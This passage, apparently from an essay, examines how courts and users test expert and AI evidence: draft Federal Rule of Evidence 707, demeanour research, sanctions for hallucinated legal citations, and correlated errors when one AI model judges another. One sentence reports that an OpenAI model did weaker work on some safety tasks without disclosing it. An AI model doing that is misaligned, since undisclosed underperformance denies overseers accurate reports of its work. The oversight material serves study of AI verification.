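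Researchers also decide in advance which flaw an expert will have and what the lawyer will ask. This lets them measure how jurors respond, but not how often real lawyers discover flaws. To measure that, they would need something like the *BMJ*'s test of reviewers, with errors planted in real case files and lawyers who did not know where the errors were.

Experiments that begin with finished testimony leave out what happens before trial, which may be their largest omission. An expert who expects hostile questions may repeat a measurement, drop a weak claim or add a caveat. A party may decide not to call its expert after a bad deposition, or settle the case. These corrections reduce the number of errors that reach the jury. Most cases end in a settlement or a guilty plea, so the threat of cross-examination affects far more expert reports than cross-examination itself does.

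Expecting cross-examination can also make an expert's report worse. The opposing side can quote any caveat, so an expert may leave out doubts that would have helped the jury. Some experts may also keep fewer notes. To measure the overall effect, researchers could give experts identical evidence with a known answer, tell only half of them that they will be cross-examined, and check both groups' reports against the answer.

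This kind of deterrence may lead a company that expects to defend its AI system's results in court to test the system more thoroughly, but it will not make the system itself reconsider a claim.

### Experts who give evidence together

Some courts let experts question one another. Australian courts and tribunals developed this procedure, called concurrent expert evidence or, informally, hot-tubbing, and English civil courts formally adopted it in 2013. The experts first write separate reports, then meet without the lawyers to prepare a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the trial they give evidence side by side. The judge asks each for an opinion on the disputed points, and they can comment on each other's answers and question each other directly. The lawyers may still ask questions.

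In the heater case, a second fire investigator would probably have asked about the thermostats without a lawyer's help. The joint statement also saves time, because a judge can focus on three disputed points instead of hearing each expert's whole opinion.

The procedure's weakness is that points on which the experts agree may go unexamined. Two specialists with the same training may share a mistake, and a forceful or eminent one may talk the other out of a correct objection. Separate written reports reduce the second danger, because the judge can see what each expert thought before the two met. In a 2016 study for the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, judges who had used the procedure generally favoured it, but their approval does not show that it made their decisions more accurate.

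The procedure also suits trials without a jury, where American judges have occasionally used it. In a jury trial, it would give the judge an unusually prominent part in the questioning. AI researchers have proposed a similar exchange in which AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a judge.

### Why AI evidence can avoid the expert rules

Parties can already offer AI output through a human expert, but that expert may know little about the system. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, a financial expert used the chatbot Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had typed or say which sources the chatbot had used. The judge used three court computers to ask Copilot for the value of a $250,000 investment and received three different answers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and $951,000.00.

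The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but they should have been identical, and there was no way to tell from them which was right. Repeating the question was a content check that took a few minutes and required no training in finance. Three identical answers would have been less informative, because the same system can repeat the same mistake.

In *State v. Puloka* the same year, a Washington State judge excluded a phone video that a defence expert had enhanced with AI software. Both courts found that the AI-generated evidence lacked general acceptance (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). Both could also question the person who had used the software.

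Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. A police officer might run a face-recognition program and tell the jury the result. The officer can explain how he ran the program but not how often it is wrong. Or a party might submit the output with a certificate that it came from the program, which doesn't show that the output is correct.

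Furman's committee, whose members include judges, practising lawyers and representatives of the Justice Department and the federal public defenders, began studying AI evidence in 2023. It reasoned that AI output resembles an expert's opinion because AI programs and experts both draw conclusions from data by methods that jurors cannot assess. Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, because the opponent cannot question whoever made it. That rule doesn't suit AI because, as Furman puts it, an AI process "cannot be cross-examined".

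A lawyer could question a chatbot, but its explanation of an earlier conclusion would be newly generated text and might not describe how it reached that conclusion. A face-recognition program cannot answer a lawyer's questions.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. In June 2025 the committee that supervises its work voted to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025).

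### What the May 2026 draft would require

By May 2026 the committee had revised the draft in response to public comments. The party offering AI output would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements and give the other side reasonable notice. Between them, the draft's text and the proposed official note offer a substitute for most of what the heater company's lawyer could test.

| What the lawyer tested | Substitute in the draft or its note | What could still go wrong |
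|---|---|---|
| Data | Sufficient inputs, and training data that represent the people in the case | The developer may keep the training data secret |
| Method | An expert who explains the system, and validation in similar conditions | The expert may not know why the system gave this particular answer |
| Earlier statements | Records that let others reproduce the output, and proof that the system has contradicted itself | The developer may have changed the system since |
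| Fees and loyalties | Evaluation by people independent of the developer, and access for the opponent | The licence may restrict testing |

A party would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown its method to be reliable. The party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes.

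This exception is sensible because a low error rate in good tests is better evidence than a fluent explanation. Nobody can fully explain how an AI or a radiologist recognises a tumour, but researchers in the MASAI trial could measure AI-supported screening without explaining each of the AI's scores.

"Similar conditions" are essential to such tests. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000 when it compares clear passport photographs. False matches would be rare if police compared one suspect with one clear image. If they searched a database of 500,000 people, the same rate would produce about 50 false matches, and a dim image from a street camera could produce many more. The fingerprint search in the Mayfield case carried the same risk of false matches.

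Records and access could give an opponent a better check than cross-examination. With access to the original version of an AI system, an opponent can rerun the case with one detail changed. The FBI's examiners could not forget their first conclusion and compare Mayfield's print afresh, and a human witness asked whether a name had affected the answer could only say no. An opponent can test an AI system for this by swapping two suspects' names and leaving their messages unchanged. If the program then names a different person as the leader of the group, the opponent has found a fault in its reasoning.

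The opponent could present such contradictions to the jury, along with reports, data and testimony from another expert. The committee compares this with the existing hearsay rule that lets a lawyer attack an absent speaker's credibility with the speaker's other statements. But the tests require money and technical help, and many criminal defendants have neither, so being granted access to the system would help them little.

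The draft also would not necessarily require the expert who explains the system to the judge to testify before the jury. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, observed that the word "provide" might let a party submit the expert's explanation in writing. Jurors could then see the output without the opposing lawyer having a witness to question about it. For such cases, the committee suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable because a machine produced it. This warning applies to all machine-generated evidence, so it might produce the same general scepticism that Levett and Kovera observed, without helping jurors identify a bad result.

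The committee considered a stricter version that would have required an expert to testify both before the judge and at trial. This would have closed the gap, but if no expert was available, it would also have excluded AI evidence that thorough tests had shown to be accurate.

### Objections from both sides

The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by its February deadline. Three supported the published draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

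The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. It argued that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges can already demand an expert through their general power over how lawyers present evidence. Federal public defenders replied that they were already seeing such evidence, and gave the example of Cellebrite, whose software copies the contents of phones. They said a plain copy may need no expert, but a program that searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships is doing an expert's work. Roth added that under the current rules a judge could admit that kind of conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem already exists, particularly in criminal cases.

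This dispute is partly about how many cases there are, and court records cannot easily settle that, because if a defence lawyer doesn't realise that a conclusion came from an AI program, nobody objects and no judge writes a ruling. Prosecutors have an interest in using such tools freely, and defenders in restricting them, but we can't tell from those motives which side is right about the number.

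Even opponents of unreliable AI evidence disagreed about the rule's effect. The American College of Trial Lawyers (ACTL) endorsed it as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts. WLF, a legal group that usually supports business, argued that the published text would let in more unreliable testimony (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). Several commenters similarly feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might encourage lawyers to leave the expert out. The revised draft partly addresses this concern by normally requiring an expert for admission.

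Others objected to borrowing the language of Rule 702. One witness, in testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), argued that judges should not have to adapt terms meant for human experts to models and algorithms, and that the committee should write standards for machine opinions. The law firm BLB&G (2026) also warned that a rule too close to the existing ones might not address problems specific to AI. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals as its reporter, replied that two sets of standards would cause confusion. When a human expert relies on AI, Rule 702 already governs the testimony, so a judge would have to apply both.

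His reply justifies using the same general requirements, but those requirements don't tell a judge what to look for. A judge would need the official note for that, since it contains questions about records, validation and independent access. A judge could ask the same questions under the current Rule 702 whenever a human expert relies on AI.

Another concern was the cost of hearings under *Daubert*, which a commentator at Above the Law, a legal news site, described as long and often pointless. The commentator predicted that lawyers would use the new rule to attack ordinary testimony that happened to involve a machine. The published draft had covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments, and many commenters found this too broad. The revision covers only artificial intelligence, but defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations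 or decisions for goals set by people. A navigation app fits that definition, so the revision exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps. The Justice Department thinks judges would apply this exemption inconsistently.

### The decision to wait

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send the revised draft for a second round of comments. Its members preferred this version to the alternatives, but they unanimously agreed to discuss it with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. They would consider it together with draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes (fabricated recordings, images or documents that a party presents as genuine). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was then more than three years from taking effect.

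Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) represents companies and the lawyers who defend them. Before the meeting, its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* returned to the gap between admitting AI evidence and testing it at trial. LCJ asked the committee to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Its members would often face this evidence in civil cases, as public defenders do in criminal ones, and both groups wanted more than a test of reliability on paper.

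Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee opened its meeting in Boston on October 15, 2026, with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Draft Rule 901(c) would first require the party alleging a fake to produce some evidence of it. The other party would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic.

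As with Rule 707, the committee had little evidence of how common the problem was. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Brinsa points out that such a survey would miss fakes that nobody questioned. The survey also turned up a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings had led to an innocent person's indictment, though nobody has established that the informant used AI to make them.

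The October discussions produced no rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cites concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI.

Until there is a rule, judges have to use the powers they already have. The judge in *Weber* held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it. A judge who orders such disclosure can also ask for the prompts, the version of the system and a record of its outputs. Without these, an opponent cannot repeat the work, and a new run may give a different answer from the one offered in evidence.

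## What manner, reputation and liability reveal about an expert

Jurors who cannot judge an expert's methods can still watch the expert speak, and they know the expert has a reputation and perhaps a licence to lose. Most people rely on such personal signals, which make up much of the evidence in Goldman's list of five sources. An AI system has no face to watch and no career to lose. How much this disadvantages its users depends on how well those signals help people judge human experts.

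### Dr. Fox's lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment in which an actor lectured to psychiatrists, psychologists and educators as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They had filled the lecture with contradictions and references to unrelated topics, and the actor delivered it with warmth and humour. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) reports that all three audiences rated him mostly favourably and that nobody saw the lecture was nonsense.

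The experiment could not show that a good manner makes people believe they have learned something when they haven't, though critics of student ratings have long cited it as proof. No audience heard a sound lecture for comparison, and the listeners answered only yes-or-no questions, none about whether they had learned anything. The host had also introduced the actor as a world expert, which may have impressed the audience as much as the actor's manner did.

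For *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed students the original video. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* that they left out the introduction, replaced yes-or-no answers with six-point scales and tried the lecture on a class that had studied game theory. The students still rated Dr. Fox favourably, but when asked directly whether they had learned anything, almost all said no.

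A 1976 follow-up by Williams and Ware, which Knight also describes, had a stronger design. They varied how much content a lecture contained and how expressively the lecturer spoke. When the delivery was flat, students gave lower ratings to the lecture with little content. When it was expressive, their ratings no longer reflected how much the lecturer had covered or how much they had learned. The lively manner hid the difference between a full lecture and an empty one, though it did not make every listener believe nonsense. Readers of AI text are usually in the same position as the students who heard the expressive lectures, because language models write polished prose whether or not the content is sound.

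### How much demeanour reveals

American judges tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour when they decide whom to believe. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Police officers and judges do no better than students.

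A listener with these rates judges 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies. If one statement in ten is a lie, a statement the listener judges to be a lie has only about a 12% chance of being one.

Seeing the speaker helps very little. People who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, those who only listened 53.0%, and those who watched video with sound 54.0%. In experiments that compared the formats directly, people who read a transcript did about as well as those who listened or watched with sound, and better than those who watched silent video. Most of the useful evidence was apparently in the words, which readers of AI text also have.

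Appearance can also count against honest people. Viewers of silent video judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had little reason to care about being believed, but only 47% when they had more at stake. Bond and DePaulo think viewers look for signs of torment, which honest people may also show when they fear they won't be believed. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a later set of meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with deception (a correlation of 0.59). A hesitant expert who is right may therefore seem more suspicious than a fluent one who is wrong.

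These experiments concerned lies, most of them told by strangers with little at stake. An expert who makes an honest mistake believes what they are saying and has no deception to reveal, so demeanour should be even less useful for finding fluent errors. It might occasionally help, as when an engineer looks uneasy about a question on a weak step, but a reader who has only the text of an answer loses very little evidence about whether it is correct.

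### Stated confidence and what users believe

Stated confidence is more useful than manner because listeners can compare it with the facts once they know them. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than if the witness had expressed doubt. After an error, the less confident witness could seem more credible. People evidently consider whether a witness's confidence is justified, as well as how confident the witness is.

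They can only ask this after somebody has exposed an error, which seldom happens with a radiologist's all-clear or a fingerprint match. With an AI system, the error may also be exposed too late to help. A person who catches a chatbot in a confident mistake can trust it less afterward, but thousands of others are reading its answers without having seen that mistake.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared users' trust in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so if it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability it gave to "B" measures its confidence. The researchers showed people the models' answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their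 estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate.

Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. The models' ordinary explanations had left out this useful information. A human expert who sounds equally sure of everything also withholds it, but an engineer can measure a model's confidence and include it in the explanation.

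This only helps if the internal confidence is well calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy after its initial training on text, but less closely after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame part of the problem on the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits doubt.

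*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. Like the Brier score for forecasts, this rule gives the best expected score to a model that is honest about its uncertainty.

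Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies. The studies explain why a model's wording may not match its accuracy, but not how large the mismatch is in current models. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's "I am certain" has to test its calibration on the kind of work they plan to give it.

### Track records that expire

An expert's past results are useful because experts change little from one case to the next. A radiologist who read mammograms well last year has the same training and similar habits this year. Her colleagues also have a fair idea of what else she can do, because human skills tend to come in familiar combinations. They would expect her to count the images in a file correctly, but not to interpret a contract.

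A name such as "ChatGPT" covers a series of different models, and good results from one may not apply to the next. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave eight generations of the free version the same set of about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked the more than 8,000 citations in the resulting documents. Early GPT-4o models hallucinated far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the rate then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase. Newer models also cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. A lawyer who trusted an earlier version could not have detected these changes from the product's name or the quality of its prose.

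The instructions and the task also affect how many errors an AI referee finds. In the planted-error test of AI referees, a longer prompt more than doubled Claude Code's detection rate in astrophysics, and GPT-5.5 was about three times as good at finding citation errors in machine-learning papers as in astrophysics papers. Most people would expect a careful human referee to be more consistent, at least within fields the referee knows.

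On the other hand, a tester can build up a model's record much faster than a person's. The Houston laboratory's hidden tests took years to yield a few hundred fingerprint results, spread over several examiners. Liu and colleagues had an average of about 1,000 citations for each model. If the citations were independent, an error rate of 6.57% measured on 1,000 of them would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. With 100 citations, the margin would be about five points, too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one. (The real margin is somewhat wider, because errors tend to cluster in the same document.)

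A model's track record goes out of date quickly, but it is easy to replace if whoever keeps it records the version, instructions, tools and type of task, and repeats the test when any of them changes. A law firm can rerun the same prompts on the day a new version comes out, before anyone uses it for a client, whereas it cannot ask a newly hired lawyer to write 100 practice briefs before starting client work.

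### Lawyers who sign what a chatbot wrote

Being held responsible for their work also gives professionals a reason to be careful, whatever their level of skill. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis in law. The signing lawyer is responsible for the filing even if a junior colleague or a computer program drafted it. A judge can therefore assume that the lawyer had a strong motive to check it.

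*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first widely publicised AI case to show the limits of that assumption. Lawyers for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. According to Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Judge Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

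Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026 and 2,334 by November 23. Many of these cases did not lead to sanctions against lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on October 12 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, and some entries were just warnings.

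Among entries for American lawyers that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000. The penalty often depended on what the lawyer did after someone noticed the problem.

| Case | The lawyer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the fake cases but left the claims they had supported | $110,204, the largest sum in the American entries |
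| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Filed a correction that did not disclose the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

A New York judge went further, ending a case as a sanction and then ordering the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a much more lenient outcome in the Seventh Circuit, where the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and even hallucinated citations and wanted sanctions.

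The table also shows a drawback of liability. A lawyer who fears a penalty has a reason to check a brief before filing it, but also a reason to hide a mistake afterwards. The courts in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that more candour would probably, or might, have earned a lighter sanction, which gives lawyers some reason to admit their mistakes.

### Whether the penalties deter anyone

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would keep lawyers from making similar mistakes, but by May 2025 he was calling that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). American entries that involve lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. In February 2025 a federal judge in Indiana had already concluded that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

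The threat of sanctions did not prevent lawyers from filing invented cases, but it may have slowed the rise. Lawyers were also using AI more. In a survey that Hicks (2026) cites in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase alone is too small to explain why entries accumulated more than twice as fast in 2026 as in 2025, but the survey doesn't show how much of their work the associates used AI for.

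Detection has improved too. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, and Charlotin finds decisions through referrals and automated searches. Professional penalties don't apply to people without a lawyer, who make up most of the entries, though a court can dismiss their claims or order them to pay costs.

The number of cases has recently begun to fall. Charlotin's database lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. Delays in recording probably explain some of the fall. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, so at least 33 of these must date from before October, and the third-quarter total may still rise. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, we can infer little from the decline about whether lawyers have become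 more careful.

Errors that are harder to notice may also be replacing invented cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500.

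Nobody knows how many such errors go unnoticed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count from the database with the roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. This is not the error rate of AI-assisted filings, because many of those cases involved no AI and the count leaves out every fake that no court discussed. To estimate that rate, researchers could look up every citation in a random sample of filings each year. Audits like this can be done on a large scale. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in research papers and estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented.

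Deterrence is likely to be weak here because a penalty encourages checking only if the person who signs thinks there may be something to find. Suppose a lawyer believes there is a one in 100 chance that a brief contains an invented case and that someone will notice it. A $3,000 fine then has an expected cost of $30, far less than the cost of an hour spent looking up citations. The risk to the lawyer's reputation should matter more, but the lawyer will discount that too if the brief looks sound. Lawyers may especially trust products made for them, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

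### Making the check cheaper

Courts could raise the penalties, or somebody could make citations easier to check. Liu and colleagues tested the second approach by planting errors in excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022 and asking AI models to find the errors, with and without access to legal databases and the web. GPT-5 with search found 82.8% of them, almost 20 percentage points more than it found without search.

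| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 with search detected |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
| The case is real but does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation differs from the original | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbering. The search also found more than ten genuine typing errors that the people who wrote the briefs had missed. The figures are detection rates only, so they don't show how often the system would question a sound citation. But a check that finds every non-existent case could stop the kind of mistake that made *Mata* famous, whatever the lawyer's motives. Lawyers still need to read the cases to catch misdescriptions, because GPT-5 missed about one in six of them.

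### Who bears the penalty

A court that fines a lawyer for relying on a model's false answer changes the lawyer's incentives but not the model. The model has no licence or savings to lose, and it will give the next user the same kind of answer. In *Mata*, the lawyers risked their careers by submitting opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Only ChatGPT's developer could change how it behaved, and the developer was not a party to the case.

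Liability can still affect the model indirectly. Lawyers who fear sanctions may pay for tools that look up each case before citing it, which gives developers a commercial reason to build them. This pressure is probably weakest for the free versions, which many people without a lawyer use. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in those versions.

An AI system also earns no fee from either side of a lawsuit, which removes one reason people distrust hired experts. But it may still not be trying to do the work well. Most professional checks assume honest effort, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety tasks without disclosing it. A lawyer who signs an AI draft is responsible for that kind of failure too, but having to sign doesn't give the lawyer a better way to notice it.

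## When one AI system checks another

A lawyer who has to sign a long AI draft may ask a second AI system to look for mistakes in it. Developers do this on a much larger scale, using language models as judges of other models' answers, often before any person has read them. An AI judge is cheap enough to check every answer, but it helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

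### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

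Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Some agreement on wrong answers is unsurprising, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. But an AI judge that compares another model's answer with its own will mark a wrong answer as right if it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

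*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that takes their accuracy into account. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are independent, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and complete agreement, they score 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to every option.

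Nine AI judges marked free-text answers without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them (an average correlation of 0.84), and a weaker link remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

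Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but newer tests have had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes did not show which one to follow.

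### How much a second AI judge catches

The formula for correlated misses requires the rate at which both models are wrong together. The 60% figure cannot be used for this, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the rate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by having AI judges pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the better answer was already known.

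| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The fourth column is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. It measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

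If two judges like those in the first row are each wrong 8% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then by the formula both will be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second judge is right 92% of the time, but it catches only about 40% of the first judge's mistakes.

A much weaker judge could catch more of a leading model's errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. If a leading model gives 1,000 verdicts and 80 are wrong, a second leading model would dispute about 32 of the wrong verdicts and 32 of the right ones. A small open model that is right 66% of the time would dispute about 44 of the wrong verdicts, but also about 300 of the right ones. Its errors are more independent mainly because it makes so many of its own. Whether the 12 extra catches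 are worth having depends on who must settle the disputes, as with arbitration in mammography.

Human experts share mistakes too. If the two Dutch radiologists who read each mammogram were equally good, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.54 between their misses, almost the same as for the leading AI judges. AI looks worse in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

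Adding more judges helps little when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. The study counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Even so, a user who saw nine models agree would probably expect far fewer than one answer in eleven to be wrong.

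### The same model again, or another company's

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get a second opinion, but usually the least informative. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

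Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check their own and one another's solutions. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family of models and least when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve wrong solutions that they or models from the same family had written.

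Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, another company's model, found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so it may have found more errors than Claude alone because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because the two models differ. A small Gemini model did no better than Claude. The records of Claude's reviews lack the raw output, and Song excluded one run of doubtful origin.

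AI models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different families. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that replacing one of two identical models with a different one made joint failures less common in all six comparisons, but whether the replacement came from the same company made no consistent difference. That experiment tried only one replacement of each kind. Someone choosing a checker can measure the overlap by giving both models the same hundred or so cases with known answers and counting the mistakes they share.

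### Giving the checker a source or a tool

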